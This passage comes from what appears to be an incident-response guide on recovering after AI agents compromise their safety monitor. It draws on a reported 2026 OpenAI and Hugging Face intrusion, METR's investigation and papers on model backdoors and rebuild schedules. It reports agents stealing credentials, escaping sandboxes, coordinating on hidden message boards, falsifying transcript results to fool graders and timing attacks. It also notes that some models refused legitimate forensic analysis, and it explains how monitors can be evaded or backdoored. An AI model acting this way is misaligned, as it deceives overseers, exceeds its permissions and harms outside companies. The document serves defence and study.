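Approval gives the lowest figures in the table, mostly because it is slow. The forty agents would request an irreversible action about every 25 seconds. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each request can approve at most 66 in 334 minutes. More than 700 requests would go unanswered, many of them legitimate, and the company would be tempted to tell the reviewer to hurry. If the reviewer spent only 25 seconds on each request, approval would offer little protection. Approval works better when irreversible actions are rare. Developers can make them rarer by, for example, having agents move files to a holding area instead of deleting them, and having a program delete the files a week later.

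Approval requests should also reach the reviewer without passing through the monitor. The system that carries out an action should decide whether the action needs approval, because an agent that describes its own command as reversible may be wrong or lying.

### OpenAI's measures of 20 July

By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had taken measures that correspond to four of the five steps:

| Access | What OpenAI did |
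|---|---|
| Outbound network | Initially denied outbound access to all workloads in the affected research environment, cut links to a service that supplied web pages, and blocked the creation of new public entry points |
| Credentials | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Shared services | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, then blocked access to the shared software service |
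| New copies | Ended six workloads that agents had created, and blocked ExploitGym from running at all |
| Records and backups | Reported no separate measure that day |

Responders removed the accounts, repositories and workloads in the first hours of the day. OpenAI does not say when it blocked the network, but it describes the block as a response to the investigation's early findings, so it probably came later. Blocking the network first would have been safer. For part of that time, responders did not know that their agents had attacked an outside company, and a block would have protected outsiders anyway.

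The block also stopped work unrelated to the incident. CISA considered this problem after SolarWinds and let agencies keep some machines online, but only if they could authoritatively identify every compromised machine and account. It warned that an intruder with widely stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user. OpenAI was in a similar position on 20 July, so blocking everything was reasonable. It has since begun replacing the block with a short list of approved destinations, and its riskiest workloads are no longer allowed any internet access, direct or indirect.

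The agents' messages had spread so far through a service meant for something else that 311 repositories were disabled. OpenAI removed the service from the environment instead of repairing it again, which also meant responders didn't have to find every place where agents might have left a message.

None of this could affect the credentials and other files that the agents had been keeping in a user's account at another company. OpenAI arranged to preserve those files and then remove them from public view. It found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these during its own response, which helped the companies realise that they might be investigating the same incident.

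### Evicting at once or watching first

Computer security specialists have long disagreed about whether to remove an intruder immediately or watch first. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), written by CISA and its counterparts in four other countries, argues for watching first and lists early blocking and early password resets among the common mistakes. If defenders block the intruder's servers, the intruder moves to new ones and the defenders lose sight of the activity. If they reset some passwords, the intruder uses others or forges new credentials. An intruder who realises that the defenders are watching may also hide, or do more damage before being removed. The advisory recommends collecting evidence first and then acting without alerting the intruder, if necessary by quietly reducing the privileges of the affected accounts.

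The case for cutting off access quickly is that the intruder is still inside. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) warns that deliberate delay can be dangerous because an attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems. It advises responders to consult their lawyers before moving an attacker into a sandbox, a sealed environment, for observation. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) leaves the choice to the defenders, who should learn as much as they can about the intrusion while weighing the risk of letting the intruder stay. It recommends the sandbox only for teams with mature capabilities.

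CISA used both approaches after SolarWinds. In December 2020, it told organisations to disconnect or switch off affected copies of Orion immediately. Only those with the expertise to copy the machine's memory right away were to do that first. Removing the intruders from the rest of the network came later and began with a study of how far they had spread. CISA gave federal agencies until July 2021 to finish, or 90 days from discovering further intruder activity.

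Such a long schedule made sense for those intruders because they had been inside some networks since at least March 2020 and seemed mainly to be collecting information. A few more weeks added little to what they had already taken, and an incomplete eviction would have left them in place. Agents move much faster. According to OpenAI, the agents at Hugging Face went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. If staff spend a week studying how far such agents have spread, the agents will spread further every day. At the pace in the example above, each hour of watching allows 14,400 more actions, about 144 of them irreversible.

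An AI developer also learns less from watching its agents than defenders learn from watching a human intruder. Defenders often have to let a human intruder continue if they want to learn the intruder's plans. Agents run on the developer's own machines, so staff can cut the network, freeze the machines with their memory intact, and study the agents' reasoning afterwards. If the monitor is compromised, staff would also be watching through a system they no longer trust. They could fall back on network and identity records, but those show what the agents did, not what they were planning.

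So it is usually better to evict agents immediately. The warnings about half-measures still apply, perhaps more strongly than with people. OpenAI found that its models had learned in training to probe their surroundings for weaknesses, particularly when they lacked the tools or internet access they expected. An agent that loses its connection but keeps running may treat the loss as another obstacle to its task. Staff should therefore halt agents at the same time as they cut off access, rather than leave them running behind an untested block.

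Agents can also hold an attack in reserve. On 13 July, agents had a working attack on OpenAI's shared service ready at 03:06 UTC, but they waited for a signal from other agents and launched the attack at 08:46. In those hours, responders who closed only the routes already in use would have left this attack's route open.

This means cutting off as much access as possible at once. Staff can block outbound network access immediately, since that needs no list, then prepare the remaining revocations and issue them together. If the preparation takes 20 minutes, the agents in the example could perform up to 4,800 actions in that time, or far fewer if they have already stopped.

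They also need to make their plan where agents can't read it. The SolarWinds intruders targeted the email accounts of IT staff and incident responders, so CISA told organisations to use a separate channel to agree on how staff and leaders would communicate, who would call whom, and what normal business could continue on the suspect network. AI developers have more reason to do this because they often give agents access to staff messages. The agent that disabled OpenAI's alerts in October had been searching a chat history. Staff can do most of the coordination on phones and accounts that no agent has ever used, provided they keep the numbers somewhere other than the company's network.

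Watching the agents before cutting off their access is still worth considering when they are slow, their actions are reversible, and independent records cover everything they can reach. A skilled team might also keep a few agents running in a sealed copy of the environment, with imitation services, to see which routes they try. The agents may notice that the services are fake and behave differently, and the sealed copy has to contain agents that have already escaped one environment. A company with only two engineers available on a Sunday morning should freeze the machines instead.

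## Working out what happened while the monitor was unreliable

Once staff have halted the agents and cut off their access, they need to find out what the agents did while the monitor was unreliable, so they can decide which accounts to delete, which code to discard and whom to warn. Investigators have to work from records that the agents may have influenced. People usually can't read all the records, so investigators also depend on AI models, which may share the agents' faults.

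### Preserving evidence before wiping machines

Wiping a machine removes whatever an agent left on it, along with the evidence of how it got there. Staff should copy the evidence first, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. The memory of a running machine is lost when somebody switches it off, and it may hold programs and keys that were never on the disk. Staff should then copy records that a system deletes on a schedule and files on outside services, which their owners may remove. They can copy disks last, provided nobody restarts the machine.

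Staff also need a copy of the compromised monitor, including its model, instructions, settings and alert history, because restoring a clean version destroys the evidence of what was wrong with the old one. They should record a cryptographic hash of every copy, store the hash elsewhere, and work only on duplicates.

On 5 July, OpenAI saved the shared software service's storage before replacing the service. The replacement started empty, so any unsaved data would have been lost. The copy of the message board that outside investigators later used dates from 20 July. It came from a store of about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million were agents' messages or pieces of files they had shared. OpenAI then reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised.

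Some evidence was lost without anyone deleting it, because the agents' working environments sometimes reset themselves and erased recent activity from the transcripts and the agents' memory. METR estimated that these resets removed the record of 3–4% of what agents did after finding the message board. One agent was puzzled to find messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending.

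Investigators can also learn what happened by running the suspect model again. Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in an incident in which it had attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated. Making it clearer to the model that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Investigators could not have learned this from the transcript alone. OpenAI encrypted its research model after the July incident and closed it to research, so METR could not question it. This quarantine is safe, but it rules out experiments like Anthropic's. A developer could instead let a few investigators run the model on a machine with no network connection.

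### Dating the exposure window

The exposure window should start at the earliest time when interference was possible. Investigators can then move the start later, but only on evidence that the suspect agent could not have produced. Suppose the invoice company discovers the copied customer table on day 60 and finds these earlier events:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | An engineer leaves a credential for the monitor's server in a file that agents can read |
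| 40 | The monitor catches a seeded test involving a temporary file, and the alert arrives |
| 47 | The identity service records an agent's first login to the monitor's server |
| 51 | Date on the altered settings file |

The date on the file suggests a window of nine days, but it is weak evidence because an agent that could log in to the server could probably change it. The login on day 47 is better evidence because the identity service that recorded it runs on a machine the agent never controlled. If that service's records are complete back to day 1, the window is 13 days.

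If the identity service keeps only ten days of records, the record of the login is already gone. The company can then use the seeded test of day 40, but only for cases involving temporary files. For all other cases, the window goes back to day 1. At about 670 sessions a day, the company has to review about 6,000 sessions for a nine-day window, 8,700 for 13 days and 39,000 for 59 days.

Nightly copies of the settings can narrow the window further. Investigators compare the middle copy with the approved version to see which half contains the first altered copy, then repeat the process on that half. With 60 copies, this takes about six comparisons. The method works only if the alteration stayed in place, because an agent that changed the settings for an hour between copies and then restored them would leave no trace in the copies.

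The window ends when a known-good monitor takes over, not when somebody discovers the problem, because the old monitor may go on clearing sessions for days after the discovery.

One incident can have several windows, because agents gain different kinds of access at different times. The dates for July, from OpenAI except where the table says otherwise, are:

| First known event | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
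| An agent writes a file of its own to the shared software service | 20 April |
| An agent posts a request to other agents | 12 May |
| Agents reach outside websites through the service | 26 May |
| Agents gain administrator rights over the service | 26 June |
| Agents falsify results in their transcripts (METR's reconstruction) | 9 July |
| Agents read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool | 19 July |

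Investigators can start at 19 July to check whether the security tool's records are reliable, but they have to go back at least to May, and perhaps to April, to find out which training runs agents contaminated by sharing answers. The first file was written 90 days before the 19 July alert, so a company that kept its logs for 30 days would have lost every trace of the first three events.

These are the earliest events found so far, and investigators often find earlier ones when they search again. In July, Anthropic dated its earliest incident to April, but it later found one from January.

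### Ranking records by who could have written them

Investigators need to know two things about each record: whether the agent could influence what went into it, and whether the agent could change it afterwards. For the July incident, the answers are roughly these:

| Record | Could agents influence what went in? | Could agents change it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections, logged on a separate machine | Only by making real connections | No |
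| Logins, logged by the identity service | Only by logging in | Only after gaining control of that service |
| Commands and results in transcripts | Yes | METR found no case |
| Reasoning in transcripts | Yes, entirely | METR found no case |
| Message board | Yes, entirely | Probably, by 19 July at the latest |
| Logs on the agent's own machine | Yes | Yes, and some did |

When two records disagree, the one higher in the table should count for more. Tamper-evident logging addresses only the second question.

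A record can become weaker evidence during an incident. The copy of the message board was taken a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it, so it is weaker evidence than a copy taken a week earlier would have been. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any way that mattered, because it saw them try and fail to edit or delete messages, and they had little reason to alter it. But METR could not rule this out, and it had no transcripts from 19 July.

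Two unreliable records can support each other if the same agent is unlikely to have falsified both. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's shared service and the outside account that OpenAI had found agents using to store files. Agents had penetrated both companies, so neither company's records could be fully trusted, but no agent had an obvious reason to plant the same evidence in both places.

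An agent's written reasoning can give investigators useful leads, but it is risky to treat it as proof. In July, agents often wrote openly about cheating and deception, which helped investigators a great deal. In another case, Anthropic relied on Claude's written reasoning when it first reported that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a closer study, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims from Claude's own statements. Questioning the model afterwards didn't settle the matter, because Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its reply.

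### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the fullest outside examination of the July incident. They spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. OpenAI chose the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential material from their report. It did not pay them, but it gave them free model use that METR valued at about $400,000.

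The investigators eventually collected about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. Getting a reasonably complete set took most of the investigation. OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of these to a transcript it had. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

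OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any test transcript that mentioned the board's address together with the prefix agents used for messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR repeated its check with another 100 messages and linked 99 of them to an agent in the larger set. With one failure in 100, investigators can be 95% confident that the missing agents wrote no more than about 4.7% of the messages, which is consistent with METR's own estimate. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, METR estimated that it could read a little over 90% of the board activity.

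Other investigators who have two records of the same events could do the same check by drawing a sample from one record and looking for it in the other. But the check measures completeness only for activity that reached the first record. Agents also exchanged files on outside services, and an agent that never used the board would not have appeared in either count.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, such as in a reply from a website, and checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates were good enough to put the main events in order, but would be unreliable for ordering two events a minute apart.

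### The falsified transcripts and OpenAI's statement

On the third visit, METR discovered that agents had made at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, show results that their commands had not produced. An earlier search for deception had missed these false results, and METR found them only after following up on that search and running another specifically for tampering.

Every false result that METR found was a small, obvious test, such as a command that should have printed one word and appeared to print another. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. METR saw no agent use the method to hide a whole series of actions or succeed in rewriting earlier entries. It argues that if agents had hidden their actions on a large scale, some moderately serious cases should also have turned up. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on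 searches that had already missed simpler cases. It also covers only the period to 13 July, and agents gained much more access to OpenAI's systems in the following week.

METR wrote that agents had altered outputs "in our actual transcripts". This seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true in any of three ways.

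OpenAI may have been describing different attempts. Its statement appears in a passage about how models tried to trick evaluators, and it covers only what OpenAI observed. But a week before both reports came out, METR had sent OpenAI a draft that included its new findings, so OpenAI probably knew about the false results.

The statement may also mean that no agent changed or deleted a log entry after it was written. METR found no such case either. On this reading, the log was intact but contained a false result.

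It may also be that no grader or monitor was misled, because none was reading the transcripts. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not use a model to read them, and OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running on these tests. METR guesses that if OpenAI had used such a model, the model would have read transcripts like the ones METR received, including the false results.

The second and third explanations are both plausible, and neither is reassuring about monitoring. OpenAI's statement can be literally true even if a monitor reading the same transcripts would have seen something that never happened. Investigators should therefore base their work on METR's finding and not assume that the results in an unedited log are genuine.

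Investigators do not need to discard the transcripts. According to METR, agents had to take preparatory steps that were visible in the transcript. Investigators can mark where these steps begin and accept anything after that point only if another record supports it. Container resets and missing endings may have removed the steps from some transcripts, so investigators should check the most important results against other records whether or not they find any.

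### When the investigator's model is a suspect

METR could not have read the 1,300 transcripts unaided. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so reading all the transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years even if each were only a million tokens long.

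METR therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI supplied. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it could not rule out that the model had lied or deliberately misled it, particularly because reading the transcripts might have made the model more likely to think of colluding with other agents. METR noticed no specific lie, but was not confident it would have noticed one.

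METR noticed plenty of ordinary errors in the analysis agents' work. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and nobody realised for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

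A reviewer who trusts an agent's reasoning too readily can damage an investigation as much as a dishonest one. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning is not always better. In another incident, the monitor would probably have caught the attack only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. Investigators should run each search with and without the reasoning, and follow up anything that either version flags.

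A model may also refuse to do the analysis. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the commercial models that refused much of Hugging Face's analysis. METR ran into similar filters at first, and OpenAI switched them off. An outside investigator without the developer's help could not have continued.

Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of days. The company later put the number of actions at 17,600, and said in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* that the successful route was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. At five minutes an action, one person would have needed about 37 working weeks to review them. Running the model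 locally also kept the stolen credentials scattered through the logs from leaving the company.

Using several models from different developers makes it less likely that one model's loyalties or blind spots will decide the result. Suppose two models each miss 20% of the important events. If their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 4%. If they shared half their misses, together they would miss 10%. That is still half of what one model would miss alone, but a third and fourth model would add little, because they would probably miss many of the same events.

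A second model may be weaker than the first and raises the cost, and a developer will hesitate to send its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor. The developer can avoid the last problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Investigators should run any model they use without network access and give it only copies of the evidence, because the transcripts are full of messages that agents wrote to recruit and direct other agents.

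People still need to check the models' work, including by reading some randomly chosen passages. METR's researchers read many passages themselves, but an analysis agent had usually chosen which ones. Reading those passages can show that a model exaggerated or misinterpreted something, but not what it left out, so people also have to read passages that every model classified as harmless.

### What a random sample can rule out

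Reading a random sample of transcripts might let investigators avoid relying on models, but it works badly for rare problems, though well for common ones. If a fraction *p* of transcripts are bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no bad ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So investigators who read *n* transcripts and find no bad ones can be 95% confident that *p* is at most about 3/*n*.

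Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts, and its staff read 3,000 at random and find all of them clean. The limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which still allows about 10,000 bad transcripts. Ruling out smaller numbers takes far more reading:

| Number of bad transcripts to rule out | Clean transcripts needed, out of 10 million |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | about 300,000 |
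| 10 | about 2.6 million |
| 1 | 9.5 million |

The figures also hold only if readers recognise every bad transcript they see. If they recognise only 70%, there could be up to about 14,300 bad transcripts in the full set even when all 3,000 in the sample look clean. Falsified transcripts make this worse, because they may look clean even to a careful reader.

One bad run can be enough to cause serious harm, so investigators also need a targeted search for particular signs of trouble. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 test runs, for example, found three incidents, which involved only six runs in total. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the six.

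### What a targeted search misses

Anthropic's fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, was in the transcripts that the first search had left out. Reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully would not have found it.

In the wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the four incidents again and nothing else as serious. Those incidents involved seven runs, and a random sample of 3,000 transcripts from the whole collection would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of including any of those runs.

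The four known incidents also served as a small test of the wider search, which found all of them. But with only four cases, the search's true catch rate could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The test was also easy, because Anthropic knew about all four incidents when it designed the search. Anthropic could learn more by planting a few hundred altered transcripts in the collection, including some in which the model argues that its actions are harmless, and counting how many the search finds.

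The search also relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of other Claude models. It found the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed, so the same reasoning evidently didn't mislead it that time. Having another developer's model review some of the 9.2 million would still be worthwhile.

Any search for particular signs will miss harm that leaves none of them. For example, a search for public network addresses won't find an agent that weakened a monitor's settings without leaving the company's network. It also can't find signs that have been erased, whether by an agent or by a reset. Investigators can't rely on victims to report what the search misses. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations from its first search, it could reach only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

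Investigators can reduce these gaps by starting from a different record, such as the network log. If they look for the transcript that accounts for each unexplained outgoing connection, they may find batches of transcripts that nobody thought to search. They can do the same with logins to the monitor's server and changes to its settings. If a connection has no matching transcript, either the records are incomplete or an unlisted agent was running.

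Staff should then focus their reading where missing a bad transcript would do the most harm. If 40 agents could log in to the monitor's server and 10,000 could not, staff should read the transcripts of all 40 closely, with help from at least two models, and sample the rest. If they read 300 of the 10,000 and find nothing wrong, up to about 100 could still be bad. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those agents could change.

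## Removing footholds and rebuilding the monitor

Staff need to replace a compromised monitor and remove whatever would let an agent back in, because undoing only the changes they know about could miss others that the records don't show. OpenAI tried to do the same with its shared software service in early July 2026, but the attempt failed within two days.

### The order of rebuilding

By this stage, staff have halted the agents and revoked the credentials they knew about. The rebuild then has four steps:

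1. Set up a new monitor from a known-good build, on clean machines with no connection to the agents or the old monitor, and close the route that the agent used to get in.
2. Replace every credential that the old system held, whether or not anyone saw an agent use it.
3. Search the systems that the new monitor will connect to for footholds.
4. Reconnect the new monitor.

Suppose the invoice company does these steps out of order while an agent that staff overlooked is still running. If the company replaces the alert channel's password before rebuilding the monitor, the agent may steal the new password too. If staff search for footholds while an old administrator key still works, the agent can create an account on a system they have already searched. If they reconnect before searching, the agent can use a forgotten account to change the new monitor's settings, and staff have to start again.

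A company should cancel all its old credentials together before it issues any replacements, even though this stops more work than replacing them gradually. In late February 2026, an attacker compromised Trivy, a security tool that scans software for flaws, and the Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* reports that the team missed some. On 19 March the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, which the team took about three hours to contain. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the team had replaced the credentials over a few days, so the attacker could have used an old one to steal the new ones.

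Staff searching for footholds should list everything that ought to exist and remove whatever is not on the list. This is more reliable than searching only for things that look malicious, because an agent can give an account an ordinary name. The list should cover accounts, keys, scheduled jobs, add-ons and every exemption in the monitor's instructions. In late June, for example, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts in the shared software service and installed add-ons that could run commands there, so deleting only the accounts would have left the add-ons in place.

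A rebuild can also bring a foothold back. On 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in the shared service's cache with their own version. If OpenAI's testing system had restarted a machine that used this image, it could have automatically run the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but the risk is a good reason to take the new monitor's software from a source that agents could never write to.

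Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also checked the software it publishes and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. The wider replacement was sensible because the company could only tell from its own records which credentials the agents had touched.

### The relapses of 8 and 19 July

OpenAI's first rebuild was a serious attempt. Responders had a replacement for the shared service running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. Besides revoking the agents' credentials, they removed the shared credential from new tests, blocked the functions that agents had used to gain administrator rights, and restricted what agents could request. The main events, in UTC, were:

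| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt service comes online |
| 6 July, 12:56 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent writes the first message on a new board |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents steal the key that the service uses to sign logins, and make themselves administrators |
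| 19 July | Agents from another model find the stolen key material and regain administrator access |

The three failed attempts on 6 July showed only that those particular requests no longer got through, not that the repair had worked. On 8 July, agents got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

OpenAI's account does not suggest that the agents used an old login or key that day. Responders had replaced the service with a clean copy of the same software, which had the same undiscovered flaws. They had also reconnected it to agents running on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use, and rebuilding the service could not remove what that model had learned. Removal is incomplete if it covers only the machines and the one route that investigators found. Staff should therefore try to break out of the rebuilt system themselves before reconnecting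 it. OpenAI has since used its own models to look for flaws in its critical systems.

The relapse of 19 July had a different cause. Agents from a separate test, using a different model, found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the service that required no login. Nobody had removed it, apparently because nobody had noticed the theft six days earlier. OpenAI points out that agents that can issue themselves new administrator credentials can control a system without keeping a program running on it.

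A foothold can therefore be just a copied key, and an agent that had no part in the theft can use it. Staff will rarely find every copy, but replacing the key makes them all useless. If OpenAI had happened to do this between 13 and 19 July, the leftover material would have stopped working, although agents might have stolen the new key in the same way.

After 19 July, OpenAI began a much fuller rebuild that covered the whole group of affected machines, their database and their storage. It also locked away the research model, which the earlier repair had left in use.

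### Why inspection cannot clear a suspect model

If staff have a copy of the monitor's weights from before the exposure window, and its fingerprint matches one stored elsewhere, they can use that copy without further inspection. Recovery is harder when no such copy exists, perhaps because the company trained its current monitor during the window with help from agents. Staff might then hope to inspect that monitor and certify it as clean.

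A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the answer an attacker wants when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that searching for one can be hopeless. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The model is accurate, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

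"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how a firm can hide a backdoor from testing in any classifier, assuming only that secure digital signatures exist. People who can query both the clean model and the altered one, but can't look inside them, have no feasible way to find even one input on which the two differ. The trigger works like a valid signature hidden in the input, so finding one without the key is as hard as forging a signature.

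Their result about inspection is stronger but covers fewer models. The inspector sees all the weights and the training data, and the firm has to use the agreed training method and data. It can tamper only with the random numbers used in training. Even then, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof covers two simple kinds of model:

- models that use random Fourier features, which pass the data through randomly chosen waves before a simple final step, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard
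- networks with one hidden layer of random units, assuming that it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a random network

Most AI monitors are large language models, which the proof about inspection doesn't cover. But the result about testing does apply to a monitor that labels actions as harmful or harmless, because that monitor is a classifier. No feasible number of seeded tests can certify a suspect monitor, and the proof about inspection suggests that finding nothing in the weights is weak evidence too. Similarly, Ivanti's checkers found nothing wrong with customers' compromised gateways. No one has reported an agent planting a backdoor in a monitor during the July or October incidents, so this danger is theoretical for now.

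Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive further training, so it isn't a dependable way to remove them. A developer can do more in advance by supplying the random numbers for training from a source that no agent controls and checking that the training used them.

### When a defender can recover the trigger

Defenders are in a better position if an agent could influence only the labels in the monitor's training data, for example by marking some harmful transcripts as harmless. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can feasibly work out any trigger rule that an attacker installs through labels alone.

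If an attacker can install a secret rule in a model by training it on labelled examples, then the rule can be learned from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and get a model that recognises the triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training won't install it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

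The proof does not cover an agent that could edit the weights or control the randomness of training, so the first thing to establish about a suspect monitor is what the agents could write to. If they could reach the weights or the training process, this method offers no assurance. The defender also needs examples of real triggers, which staff who do not know that a backdoor exists won't have. They might get some from an investigation that turns up harmful actions the monitor should have caught.

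### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Staff may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

For example, a program that adds two numbers might give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three requests avoid the faulty inputs about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 101 rounds, that answer is wrong at most about 1% of the time, even if the program always fails on the original *x* and *y*.

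This works because addition has a simple structure, which lets the user replace one question with random ones that have a known relation to it. The proofs extend the idea to tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or depend mostly on a few simple patterns. Staff can directly check anything the proofs assume about the suspect model. But nobody knows of a comparable structure for judging whether an agent's transcript shows misconduct, so staff can't split a transcript into random ones and combine the verdicts.

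Goldwasser and colleagues call their work preliminary evidence that such methods could help with real systems. Until the methods do help, a company that can't establish where its monitor's weights came from should quarantine the model and use another, such as a version from before the exposure window or a model from a different developer.

### Rebuilding on a schedule

Regularly rebuilding the monitor, even when nothing seems wrong, can limit the damage from a compromise that nobody has noticed.

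*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem as a game of stealthy takeover. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a key or a machine. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, and players learn who has control only by moving. Each tries to hold the resource for as long as possible without moving too often, because every move lowers that player's score. For the operator of a monitor, rebuilding it is a move. A later version of the game, *BG-FlipIn* (2025), adds insiders, who are similar to a company's own agents.

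The best interval between rebuilds depends on three numbers:

- *c*, the cost of one rebuild
- *λ*, the average number of compromises per hour
- *h*, the loss for each hour that a compromised monitor stays in use

If staff rebuild every *T* hours, the rebuilds cost *c*/*T* per hour. The chance of a compromise between two rebuilds is about *λT*, provided this is small. The compromise is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, so it lasts *T*/2 hours on average and costs *hT*/2. The expected loss is therefore *λT* × *hT*/2 per interval, or *λhT*/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is

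*c*/*T* + *λhT*/2

A longer interval makes the rebuilds cheaper but the compromises more expensive. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λh*))

If a rebuild costs $2,000, a compromise happens once per 1,000 hours, and each compromised hour costs $10,000, then *T* is √(4,000/10), or 20 hours.

| Hours between rebuilds | Rebuilds, per hour | Compromises, per hour | Total |
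|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $400 | $25 | $425 |
| 10 | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 20 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 40 | $50 | $200 | $250 |
| 80 | $25 | $400 | $425 |

The 20-hour interval works fairly well even if the estimates behind it are bad. If compromises are four times as frequent as staff believe, the best interval is 10 hours, but rebuilding every 20 hours increases the total loss by only 25% over the minimum. This helps because nobody can directly count compromises that go unnoticed.

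Van Dijk and colleagues give an exact equation for the best time between moves for a player whose opponent moves at random times. With these numbers, the answer is 20.1 hours. They also show that a player should stop competing if attacks are frequent enough. In this example, the company should stop rebuilding if compromises happen more than once every 12 minutes, because the monitor would rarely stay sound long enough to justify rebuilding it.

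Regular rebuilds also shorten the exposure window. If each rebuild removes the compromise, staff have to review at most 20 hours of cleared sessions each time. At the invoice company, that is about 560 sessions, compared with 39,000 for the 59-day window in the earlier example.

### Where the schedule fails

The formula assumes that compromises happen at random, but an agent that learns the schedule can compromise the monitor just after each rebuild. In the game, an attacker who does this against a fixed schedule has control almost all the time. Agents could easily share the schedule on a message board like the one in July.

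Staff can make the next rebuild unpredictable by choosing the intervals at random, but this costs more. When a rebuild is equally likely at any moment, a compromise lasts for the full average interval instead of half of it. In the example, the best average interval falls to about 14 hours, and the total cost rises from $200 to about $283 per hour. In simulations, Van Dijk and colleagues did better by waiting a fixed time after each move and then adding a random delay.

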